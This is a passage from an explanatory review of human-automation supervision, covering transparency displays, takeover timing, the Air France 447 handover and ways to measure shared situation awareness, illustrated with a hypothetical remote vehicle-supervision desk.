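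The supervisor has only 6 seconds to answer vehicle 3's request to mount the kerb. Someone who reads four words per second would need all 6 seconds to read a 24-word explanation. A designer could put the proposed action and the deadline first, and the reasoning below them for the supervisor to read when there is time.

The navigators only had to interpret the display, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervisors who have other work to do. Three of its four authors had previously reviewed 17 experiments on transparency. They found a promising trend towards better awareness and performance, with no extra workload, when people supervised a machine or responded to its proposals. They did not extend this conclusion to people who only monitored. Results also varied with the task, the type of machine, and how well designers had integrated the extra information into the main display.

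The results of meta-analyses, which pool effect sizes across studies, are less clear. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. By contrast, a 2024 experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, cites Sargent, Walters and Wickens's *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023) among reviews that associate transparency with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or a higher workload.

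These results are compatible because ten varied studies can easily miss a modest effect, and using a machine's advice accurately is only part of doing a task well. Better awareness should help somewhat, since *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between awareness and task performance. Designers can therefore expect transparency to improve awareness more reliably than it improves performance.

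Bhaskara reviewed five early experiments and found that showing a machine's reasoning generally improved performance, but adding more information sometimes reduced it. Only one of the five measured awareness, and found that it improved when the display included the machine's reasoning and predictions, but not when the display also included uncertainty. The effects on trust were inconsistent. In one experiment people trusted the machine more only if it showed its uncertainty, and in another showing its reasoning increased trust but showing its uncertainty did not.

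### When the advice is wrong

Transparency is most valuable if it helps people reject bad advice, because a supervisor who accepts everything already benefits from the good advice. The evidence that it helps people reject bad advice is weaker than the evidence that it helps in general.

In the 2024 experiment, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. For half the missions, the display showed only how the aid weighed travel time, fuel use and the risk of detection. For the other half, it also showed the aid's calculations and the predicted effects of conditions such as rain. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the aid more.

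About half the students also saw a confidence rating for each of the aid's recommendations, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students rejected more of the aid's advice, both right and wrong, when the rating was only "somewhat" confident. Seeing the ratings made no overall difference to accuracy.

These changes can cancel out. Suppose the aid gives 150 right recommendations and 50 wrong ones. A student who accepts 135 of the right ones and rejects 30 of the wrong ones makes 165 correct choices. A warier student who accepts 126 of the right ones and rejects 39 of the wrong ones also makes 165, because rejecting nine more wrong recommendations is offset by rejecting nine more right ones.

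In a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots used an aid that gave advice about ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's confidence in its advice were less likely to follow it blindly, but many of them always disagreed when its confidence was low, and so rejected some good advice.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also describes earlier experiments in which transparency made people more likely to agree with the machine. They got better at telling good advice from bad, but mainly because they accepted more of the good advice. In a 2021 experiment led by Bhaskara, people with a more transparent aid were worse at rejecting wrong advice. They may have taken the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality without checking its content.

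Research on simulated army convoys suggests that the content of an explanation matters. In the first of two experiments in *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 people each supervised a convoy of three vehicles. Over three missions, a software agent recommended 18 route changes, 6 of them wrong. One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw the reasons, such as a possible threat on the planned route. A third saw the recommendations, the reasons and how many hours old the information was.

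People who saw the reasons accepted wrong recommendations less often, which Wright and colleagues used as their measure of complacency. Adding the age of the information increased complacency again and reduced performance. Participants could not easily tell whether a six-hour-old report, for example, was still true. An uncertain fact is more useful to a supervisor if it comes with a way to check it, such as a camera to open or a person to call.

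In the second experiment, people had information about the alternative route as well as the current one, and seeing the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency. People who can judge a recommendation from the map may need the agent's explanation less.

Newer experiments have combined transparency with other aids. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), people studied extra information more closely when they had no recommendation to follow, but the information improved their performance only when it came with a recommendation. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) again reports that transparency made people faster and more accurate, but feedback meant to correct their level of trust did not improve accuracy. The same Australian research grant supported both experiments, so replication by an unconnected laboratory would be useful.

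If the invented company adds reasons to its vehicles' requests, it should count how many wrong requests its supervisors approve before and after the change. Faster answers and higher trust could both be signs that supervisors have stopped checking.

### Choosing a channel

A message can reach the supervisor through sight, sound or touch. Supervisors already have a lot to look at, and according to one theory of attention, tasks that use different senses interfere with each other less than tasks that use the same sense.

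*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, Cranfield University, 2026) tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff monitored a simulated autonomous car and a simulated drone. In each trial, up to three other vehicles or drones approached from about 50 metres away at 15 metres per second. Participants used screens with four camera views, the vest alone, or both.

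A vibration on the back gave the horizontal direction of each hazard. For the drone, a vibration on the upper chest meant the hazard was above, and one on the abdomen meant it was below. The researchers switched to single-point vibrations because the sweeping ones they tried first confused people when there were several hazards.

After each trial, participants rated their own awareness and workload. Possible scores on the awareness scale range from −23 to 67.

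| Display | Awareness, car | Awareness, drone | Workload, car | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Screens and vest | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

(The text of the paper gives 23.69 for the car with screens and vest, but its separate ratings add up to about 25.4, which supports the figure here.)

Both displays that included the vest produced significantly higher awareness ratings than the screens alone, and workload did not differ significantly. The drone was harder to monitor than the car. Wang and colleagues conclude that touch alone is enough for awareness of hazards, but this goes further than their evidence.

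The rating scale may have favoured the vest. It adds people's ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding the situation was. With the screens off, the average demand rating for the drone fell from 5.76 to 4.67. Three questions measure demand, so this fall accounts for 3.3 of the 5.5 points by which the vest alone beat the screens. A person who sees less of a situation may find it less complicated, which would raise their awareness score. The effect of the display on demand ratings narrowly missed statistical significance, so this explanation is tentative. Ratings of understanding alone were not significantly higher for the vest without screens than for the screens without the vest.

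The participants also reported the number, location and order of the hazards, which would have been a more direct test of awareness, but the paper does not give the accuracy of their answers.

Another difficulty is that the vest supplied extra information as well as using a different sense. It received the hazards' exact locations from the simulation, whereas people with only the screens had to find the hazards in the camera views. A fairer comparison would have marked the hazards on the screens too. A vest on a real system would depend on detection software, which misses some hazards and raises false alarms.

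The meta-analysis *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) found that people often responded faster to vibrations at the hands than in the seat, though this depended on the context.

The supervisor at the invented desk oversees twelve vehicles on different streets, so a vibration on the left side of the body would not indicate any obvious direction. A vibrating wristband could still signal that a request is waiting, but the details would have to be on the screen, because a fallen branch and a woman with a pushchair would be hard to describe through vibrations.

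### What the machine can know about its supervisor

Lyons used the term "robot-of-human" transparency for the information a robot conveys about its human partner, including who is responsible for each task and whether the person is tired or distressed. The robot could respond to fatigue or distress by alerting the person, recommending more automation or, if safety required it, taking control.

Some of this information needs no special sensors. The software at the hypothetical desk already records which camera the supervisor has opened, which requests are unanswered and how long recent answers took. It could use this record to delay vehicle 3's request while the supervisor is busy. The record shows what the supervisor is doing but not how much they understand.

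Gaze is a more direct clue to attention. Cars with partial automation often have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes or head and triggers a warning if the driver looks away from the road for too long. This warning might have helped the operator in Tempe, who was looking down before the crash, but it would not have helped the captain of the *Royal Majesty*, who was already looking in the right place.

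Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, tried to estimate awareness itself. (This is Tristan Endsley, not Mica Endsley.) They had 31 people operate a simplified flight simulator for 24 minutes while wearing six kinds of sensors, which recorded brain waves (EEG), blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating.

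The researchers paused the simulation twelve times, blanked the display and asked 18 yes-or-no questions about the situation. The questions tested perception (such as whether a pump was on), comprehension (such as whether the fuel in a tank was rising or falling) and projection (such as whether the fuel would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds). They then built statistical models to predict people's scores from the sensor data and tested the models on scores they had set aside.

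The table shows how much of the variation in those scores the models predicted. A value of 1 would be perfect, and 0 would be no better than guessing the average score every time.

| Sensors | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Brain waves | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| All six, combined | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

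The signals contain some information about awareness. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the sensor data, none of the 50 sets of models they built on the shuffled scores did as well. But even the best value, 0.48, means a typical error only 28 per cent smaller than that from guessing the average, because √(1 − 0.48) is about 0.72.

Software could use the best of these models to alert someone whenever its estimate of the supervisor's awareness was in the lowest tenth. If the estimates and the true scores both follow bell curves, the software would catch about 46 per cent of the periods when true awareness was in its lowest tenth, and about 54 per cent of its alerts would be false.

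The models could perform worse with a new supervisor, because they had learned from other trials by the same 31 people, and people's bodies respond very differently. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so the test scores overlapped with some of the training scores, which may have made the predictions look better. Three trials last about six minutes, so each score covers a much longer period than the few seconds available for approving vehicle 3's request.

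Smith and colleagues say the information may not yet be useful for intervening in real time. Brain-wave sensors were among the most useful, but they took the longest to attach and are sensitive to movement. The study also included only people who could read the screen without glasses, which would exclude many supervisors.

It's also unclear how the machine should respond to an estimate of low awareness. Smith and colleagues suggest that it could return some tasks to people as their awareness falls, to keep them involved, but take tasks away if their awareness becomes critically low. Because these responses are opposites, an error in the estimate could give more work to someone who is already overwhelmed. In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) reports from a meta-analysis that automation that reallocates work in this way reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance.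 This supports reallocating work, but it does not show that body sensors are accurate enough to control the reallocation.

Monitoring also reduces supervisors' privacy. Recordings of the heart and brain can reveal medical conditions, and an employer can use a log of where people look to see who was tired or distracted and when. If supervisors expect punishment for looking away, they may learn to keep their eyes on the screen whether or not they are paying attention, which would make the measurement less useful. To protect privacy, a company can collect less data. In the convoy experiments, for example, Wright and colleagues recorded gaze coordinates but no video of people's eyes or faces. A company can also delete the data at the end of each shift and keep it away from managers who assess performance.

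### Passing on information before being asked

Members of a good team share some information without being asked. Researchers on teamwork call this *pushing* information, as opposed to *pulling* it, which means asking for it. Pulling works only if people know there is something to ask about. The hypothetical supervisor would not think to ask about vehicle 5's battery if it had been fine all week, and vehicle 5's software has no way to request information about a street closure the town announced ten minutes ago.

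A research group at Arizona State University studied this with a simulated drone that takes reconnaissance photographs and is operated by a crew of three. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls the aircraft, and the photographer needs the right speed and height for each picture. In the crews that Lematta (2019) describes, the navigator and photographer were people and the pilot was synthetic. In some experiments the pilot was a computer model of human thinking, and in some later ones an experimenter played the part of the machine.

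*Team Situation Awareness in Next Generation Combat Vehicle* (Kim, 2021) reports that a 2017 study by Demir and colleagues found that teams with a synthetic member had lower team awareness and performed worse than all-human teams because they shared too little information. The mixed teams volunteered less information and requested less. The synthetic pilot's limited ability to communicate probably explains part of this. The human members may also have adapted by offering less, since people have less reason to share information with a teammate who rarely gives them anything useful.

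Programming the machine to send more messages without being asked can help, but the supervisor has to spend time on each one. If each of the twelve invented vehicles sent three such messages an hour, and each message took the supervisor 20 seconds to deal with, the messages would take up 12 minutes of every hour. If the vehicles sent nothing and the supervisor checked each one every 12 minutes, a new problem would go unnoticed for 6 minutes on average.

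A sensible compromise is for a vehicle to send a message only when the information would change what the supervisor does. Vehicle 5's software should send a message as soon as it predicts that the vehicle cannot finish its round, but it should not report every percentage point of battery charge. The same rule applies to the supervisor, who should enter the street closure right away if a vehicle is due to pass through.

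Teams can also agree in advance on who does what. Kim compared two ways of preparing 22 teams for simulated missions with combat vehicles. Some teams received detailed instructions that listed each person's tasks, while others received a brief outline and had to work out the rest by talking. Kim expected the discussion to improve team awareness, but the teams with detailed instructions scored higher on one of four measures, awareness of calls about artillery, and the two groups did not differ on the other three. This is weak evidence for detailed instructions, but the experiment does not support the idea that teams develop better awareness if they work out their own routines.

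## Handing control back to the supervisor

A handover is the transfer of control from a machine to a person. Some are planned, such as when a self-driving car reaches the end of the motorway it can drive on. Others follow a fault or an unexpected obstacle. The person usually has the controls well before understanding the situation, and much of the danger comes from that delay.

### From alert to steady control

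Suppose the invented company gives its supervisor a steering wheel and pedals for emergencies. Vehicle 10 is on the ring road, approaching roadworks where the lane markings end, and its software cannot drive without them. Control then passes in seven steps:

1. The software detects that the vehicle is about to reach its limit.
2. It alerts the supervisor.
3. The supervisor looks at the camera views.
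4. The supervisor works out that the markings have gone and that a van is alongside.
5. The supervisor decides whether to brake or follow the cones.
6. The supervisor brakes or steers.
7. Control settles, and the vehicle moves steadily or stops.

A delay at any step leaves less time for the later steps. People can also act before they understand the situation, for example by braking hard at the sound of the alarm.

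Researchers use different end points when timing a takeover. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists the moments when drivers move their gaze, look at the road, touch the wheel and intervene. Most studies report the time until the driver intervenes as the *takeover time*. Intervening is commonly defined as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by 10 per cent. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), participants took over by pressing a red button on the steering wheel, which a person can do without looking at the road.

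Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) count only the driver's first deliberate input in their review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They point out that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly changes with the situation, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. But a deliberate input can still be wrong, so even this stricter measure does not show when the driver understood what was happening.

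### How long people take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments, all but five of them in driving simulators, with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds. Averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry. The table gives the effects they found within experiments.

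| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 seconds |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 second |
| Alert by sound or vibration instead of sight alone* | −1.41 seconds |

(An asterisk marks an effect based on five or fewer studies.)

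Older drivers were not consistently slower to take over, although reactions generally slow with age. Zhang and colleagues suggest that takeover time depends on motivation as well as ability. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seats before they take over, so a long takeover time can mean that a driver is being careful.

These averages are a poor guide to how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. Experimenters also generally left out drivers who never responded, which makes the averages too low. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using their results to set a safe time budget, the time between the alert and the machine's limit. They cite one earlier review that found less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and another that considered 10 seconds enough.

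Takeover times also vary outside the simulator. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported. Those drivers were probably watching the road for trouble, unlike simulator participants occupied with a film or a phone.

### Whether the takeover goes well

A fast response is not always safe. In several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, short time budgets led drivers to brake or steer quickly but dangerously.

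Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of partially automated cars and analysed 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers began to intervene before the automation disengaged.

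In 2,031 cases, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the change of control than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the automation disengaged.

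A gap that is already closing keeps closing until the brakes take effect, whoever applies them, so the result does not mean that the drivers did worse than the automation would have. A study that stops measuring at the driver's first input will often miss the most dangerous moment. The result also gives carmakers a reason to keep collision avoidance active after the driver has taken over.

### Working out the time budget

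Vehicle 10 is travelling at 15 metres per second when its software detects the roadworks 90 metres ahead, so the time budget is 90/15 = 6 seconds. A person in the vehicle who took over in the average time of 2.72 seconds would start to brake after 41 metres, with 49 metres left. Firm braking at 3 metres per second squared takes 15²/(2 × 3) = 37.5 metres, so the vehicle would stop about 12 metres short of the roadworks.

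The last moment to start braking at that rate is after (90 − 37.5)/15 = 3.5 seconds, so the 6 seconds are less comfortable than they look. A person who starts after 4.5 seconds has 22.5 metres left and must brake at 5 metres per second squared.

Many people would miss the 3.5-second deadline. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, young drivers talking on the phone in dense traffic took 3.66 seconds on average to start taking over, with a standard deviation of 1.24. Takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. If these times follow a log-normal curve, which has such a tail, nearly half of the drivers would take more than 3.5 seconds to start, and about 5 per cent would take more than 6.

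The company can allow more time in several ways. The table uses the earlier review's 10-second budget, which is only a rough guide.

| Option | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the limit earlier | 15 × 10 | Warning distance of 150 metres |
| Drive more slowly | 90/10 | Speed of 9 metres per second |
| Start braking at the alert | 15²/(2 × 90) | Braking at 1.25 metres per second squared, with a stop after 12 seconds |

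The last option doubles the original budget without better sensors or a lower cruising speed. If nobody responds, vehicle 10 stops at the edge of the roadworks. In practice the company would want it to brake slightly harder and stop sooner.

### Taking over from a desk

All these times are for people already sitting in a driving seat. According to the experts Wolf and Diermeyer consulted, a remote operator first has to check and confirm the vehicle's notification, connect to the vehicle and assess the scene. After driving past the obstacle, the operator guides the vehicle to a safe state, requests autonomous driving and monitors the vehicle until the connection ends. One expert stressed that the vehicle must notify the operator when it can drive itself again. Without that message, the operator could hand back control too early.

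A link delay of half a second each way cuts the time budget from 6 seconds to 5, because vehicle 10 travels 7.5 metres before its picture reaches the desk and another 7.5 before a command reaches the brakes. The share of people who respond too late then rises from about 5 to about 13 per cent, even if remote operators are otherwise as fast as the drivers on the phone. Restoring a 10-second budget would require either a warning distance of 165 metres or a speed of about 8 metres per second.

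Remote operators also lack some of the cues that drivers rely on, because they do not feel the vehicle move and may not hear the engine or the traffic. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) describes how this makes speed, acceleration, the slope of the road and the feel of the pedals hard to judge. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), which analysed remote driving in Las Vegas, also found that delay and limited physical feedback affected operators' perception and control. Operators braked, accelerated and steered less harshly as they gained experience, so training helps, but it cannot shorten the delay.

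*Guiding, not Driving* proposes that operators give commands and leave the driving to the vehicle, which is how the invented supervisor normally works. If the vehicle is stationary, a command such as "follow the cones on the left" can arrive half a second late without harm. The approach works only if the vehicle's software can still carry out the command safely.

### Who decides when control changes hands

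Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, tested whether the person or the machine should decide when to transfer control. Twenty-four Army aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: responding to warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks. Software estimated their workload from the demands of the tasks. It could take over a task when the estimate was high and return one when the estimate was low.

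Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In the *forced* sessions, the software moved tasks back and forth by itself. In the *voluntary* sessions, it suggested a change by colouring a switch, and the aviator decided whether to make it. A panel showed the estimated workload and the software's thresholds in the *transparent* sessions but not in the *opaque* ones. The researchers froze the simulation at intervals to test the aviators' awareness.

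| Average score | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Voluntary handoffs clearly improved comprehension with either display, though they slightly reduced perception. Aviators also did better on the radio task. Part of the gain in comprehension may come from aviators remembering their own actions, since one question was about which tasks the software had recently been doing, and that is easier to answer for someone who worked the switches. Still, a person needs this information before taking over.

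Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays as the default because, according to their summary, these improve projection and make multitasking more efficient. The averages in their table show the opposite on both points, although transparent displays were associated with lower comprehension, mostly when handoffs were forced. Their report supports giving people a choice about handoffs, but until the laboratory explains the discrepancy, it is poor evidence for hiding the software's reasoning.

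The choice also depends on having time to make it. Aviators in the experiment could ignore a suggestion without risking a crash, but vehicle 10's software cannot keep driving while the supervisor decides whether to accept control.

### Air France 447

When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and control passed to two co-pilots who had no time to prepare and no choice about taking over. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet, and the captain had left the cockpit to rest. The final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, reconstructs the handover almost second by second.

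The software rejected the inconsistent speeds, as its designers intended. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's account, the flight controls also switched to a mode with fewer protections against dangerous manoeuvres. The co-pilot at the controls said "I have the controls" almost at once, which was a very fast takeover by the usual measure.

The two pilots then had to work out the state of the aircraft from the same readings the software had rejected. The speed on the left display had dropped from about 275 knots to 60 and stayed wrong for 29 seconds. The warning screen showed no procedure to follow. The pilot flying raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed.

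| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

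The alarms and displays made the situation harder to understand. Another alert tone sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The guidance bars on the pilots' displays disappeared and then came back, indicating that the nose should go up, and the investigators think the pilot flying probably followed them. The monitoring co-pilot switched his colleague's display to another source of speed data just before the original source recovered, so the wrong speed stayed on the screen longer.

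The stall warning became misleading. When the aircraft's angle to the airflow grew extreme, the computers treated the speed readings as invalid and the warning stopped. When the pilot later correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The crew never identified the stall. The captain had not seen how the trouble began, and he had no time to ask his colleagues the questions he needed to make sense of it.

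The BEA also attributed the accident to the crew's control inputs and their failure to apply the procedure for unreliable speeds. Both criticisms are fair, but the sensors needed only about a minute to recover. Software that held the nose at its previous angle might have been enough for that minute, although the engines were producing less thrust than level flight required and the aircraft would have slowed. Either way, someone who joins an emergency late needs a short history as well as the current readings. A remote operator always joins late, as the captain did, so the first screen they see could replay the vehicle's last ten seconds.

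### Where each design fails

To warn drivers earlier, Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors with a longer range and data from other vehicles. Earlier warning is impossible when nothing reveals the limit in advance, as with the ice on flight 447. A warning can also come too early. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that people may take an early request for a false alarm, and conclude that outcomes get worse when the time budget is unnecessarily long. They propose a budget that adapts to the driver, equal to the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. This is sensible if the prediction is good, but if the software misclassified a sleeping driver as alert, the budget would be too short.

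Staged alerts start with a quiet notice, such as "roadworks in one minute", and become more insistent as the limit approaches. The notice lets people finish what they are doing, and it is supported by the finding that people take over faster when they expect to. The later stages should include sound or vibration, since someone who is reading could miss a message on a screen. Staging fails when a fault leaves no time for the early stages, or when several systems raise alarms together, as they did in the cockpit.

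Keeping people partly engaged shortens the takeover. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, drivers who had to watch the road took over in an estimated 1.62 seconds, compared with 2.15 seconds for drivers who did not. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and nobody can stay engaged with twelve vehicles at once. Regular practice is a more realistic way to keep remote supervisors engaged. The one-second gain from a single earlier takeover suggests that drills would help, though part of that gain may come from expecting another request in the same experiment.

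Having the machine reach a safe stop without help is the best default for slow road vehicles because it does not depend on anyone's reaction time. This approach fails where stopping is dangerous or impossible. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, a vehicle that brakes on a fast road may be hit from behind, and the taxis that stalled during San Francisco's power cut blocked emergency crews. The machine also needs working brakes and enough reliable sensor data to choose a place to stop.

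All four designs depend on the machine detecting its own limit. Vehicle 9's software treats its slipped position as correct, so it would not request help or begin a stop. The supervisor has to start that takeover, as drivers in Wang and Zhou's recordings often did. The desk therefore needs an independent check on the vehicle's position and a stop button that works at any time.

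## Measuring whether awareness is shared

A company that adds a position check or redesigns a display needs to know whether the change helps its supervisors understand more. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which combines 14 earlier reviews, found 38 tools for measuring awareness. Researchers built these tools for people, so a test of *shared* awareness also needs a way to read the machine's representation of the situation and an independent record of what the situation actually was.

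### Four ways to measure a supervisor's awareness

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests a supervisor's awareness by freezing a simulation of the task. The researcher first turns the list of information needs into questions at all three levels of awareness. At moments the supervisor cannot predict, the simulation stops, the screens go blank, and the supervisor answers a batch of questions, such as which vehicles are waiting for a reply, whether vehicle 5 can finish its round, and which vehicle will need help next. The simulation then resumes, and the researcher scores the answers against the true state at the time of the freeze. Smith and colleagues used freezes of this kind to check their body sensors.

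The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the task running and the screens on. The supervisor receives a prompt, accepts it when there is time, and then answers one question. The researcher records both the answer and how long it took. Someone who knows where to find a fact on the display will answer quickly, so SPAM gives credit for knowing where to look, even if the supervisor hasn't memorized the fact. The pilots in Hutchins's cockpit, who relied on speed bugs instead of memorizing the speeds, would do better on SPAM than on SAGAT.

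The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that people fill in after the task. They rate how demanding the situation was, how much attention they had to give it (supply), and how well they understood it. The score is:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

With ratings of 15 for understanding, 12 for demand and 18 for supply, the score is 15 − (12 − 18) = 21. If the same person finds the next shift easier and rates demand at 9, the score rises to 24, even if they know no more than before. The Cranfield experiment with the vibrating vest may have had this problem.

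Researchers can also infer awareness from gaze, body signals or behaviour. They can do this continuously and without asking questions, but they must check every inference against one of the other methods.

| Method | What it disturbs | What it misses | What it can mistake for awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | The flow of the task | Facts the supervisor would look up when needed | Lucky guesses |
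| SPAM | Attention, by adding a task | Busy moments, if the supervisor puts off the question | A light workload |
| SART | Nothing during the task | Errors the supervisor doesn't know about | Confidence, or a good result |
| Gaze | Little, once the equipment works | Comprehension and projection | Looking without taking anything in |

SART has the weakest support of the three questioning methods. Most studies that compared it with probes (questions with a right answer) found no significant correlation. In one experiment, which used QUASA to record accuracy and confidence separately, people with higher SART scores were more confident but less accurate. This is a serious defect for supervision, because a supervisor who doesn't know that vehicle 9 is in the bus lane has no reason to report low awareness.

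Eye tracking has had mixed results as a measure of situation awareness. *Measuring Situation Awareness* cites a review in which ten studies used eye tracking alongside SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation between eye-tracking measures and SAGAT scores. Eye behavior that people control, such as how long they look at something, was related to awareness, but blinking and pupil size were not. Brain-wave recordings correlated with probe scores in all three studies that used them.

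Shen (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, used physiological signals from 31 people doing a simulated flight task with freezes to classify their awareness as high or low. The models beat guesswork for perception and comprehension, but for projection they did not significantly outperform a rule that gave everyone the same label. Smith and colleagues had found projection the easiest level to predict in a very similar experiment, so it remains unclear how well these signals can predict projection.

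Trained observers can also rate awareness from what people do and say. On several hospital rating scales, observers agreed less about awareness than about other skills, presumably because awareness is harder to see.

### Freeze probes and real-time probes compared

In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley compared SAGAT with SPAM. Her main measure was *sensitivity*, the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports the figures below.

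| | SAGAT | SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.5% of 152 studies | 64% |
| Sensitivity in the studies that followed the intended procedure | 94% of 64 studies | Not reported |
| Studies in which the questions harmed performance or raised workload | 0 of 11 | 6 of 15 |

The intended procedure includes freezing the task partway through to ask questions, analyzing each level of awareness or each question separately, and having enough participants. Some researchers asked their questions only at the end, or added all the answers into one score.

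The comparison favours SAGAT, but Endsley invented SAGAT. Her measure of sensitivity is also a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, so a method that registered a difference in every study, including those where none existed, would score 100 per cent. Publication bias could also raise the figures for both methods. SAGAT's 94 per cent comes from a filtered set of studies and is not comparable with SPAM's figure unless the SPAM studies are filtered in the same way. Without the filter, SAGAT scores 85.5 per cent and SPAM 64 per cent.

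Endsley also objects that SPAM scores correlate with workload, which suggests that SPAM partly measures how busy people are. That may be true, but awareness itself seems to depend on workload, so a good measure of awareness should show some correlation with it. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that when people inspected a site with unmanned vehicles, their awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload rose.

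Other reviewers disagree with her about disruption. One review found SAGAT intrusive and cited a study on construction work in which SPAM was less intrusive. SAGAT is still the better-tested choice for a simulator, but it can't be used on a live desk because nobody can freeze the traffic. In *Situation awareness measurement*, an older review written with military command systems in mind, Salmon and colleagues concluded that there was not yet a valid and reliable technique for such settings.

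### Scoring what is shared

Suppose a researcher freezes a simulation of the invented desk and asks the supervisor and the vehicles' software the same ten questions, each about a fact they both need. The supervisor answers seven correctly and the software answers eight, with six that both get right. On one question, they give the same wrong answer.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
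| **Supervisor right** | 6 | 1 |
| **Supervisor wrong** | 2 | 1 |

The supervisor and the system agree on 7 of the 10 questions, but only 6 of those shared answers are correct. Both name the wrong road for vehicle 9 because both rely on the slipped position estimate. A researcher who compared their answers only with each other would score shared awareness at 70 per cent, counting the most dangerous error as a correct answer.

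The problems in the other cells need different repairs, which a single score for shared awareness would not distinguish. Only the supervisor knows that the cars in front of vehicle 7 are parked, so the supervisor needs a quick way to correct the software. Only the software has registered the chain across an entrance and vehicle 5's shortage of charge, so the display has to show both more clearly. Vehicle 9 needs a second source of position data.

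The questions need several possible answers. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so the researcher cannot tell whether they have a common source or are unrelated mistakes. "Which road is vehicle 9 on?" is a better question because, if there are five wrong roads to choose from, unrelated errors would match only about one time in five.

Ten questions are also far too few. If 6 out of 10 are correctly shared, the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 83 per cent. Twenty freezes with ten questions each would narrow that range to about 53 to 67 per cent if the observed proportion stayed the same. The actual range would be somewhat wider, because answers from the same freeze tend to be right or wrong together.

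### Reading the machine's answer

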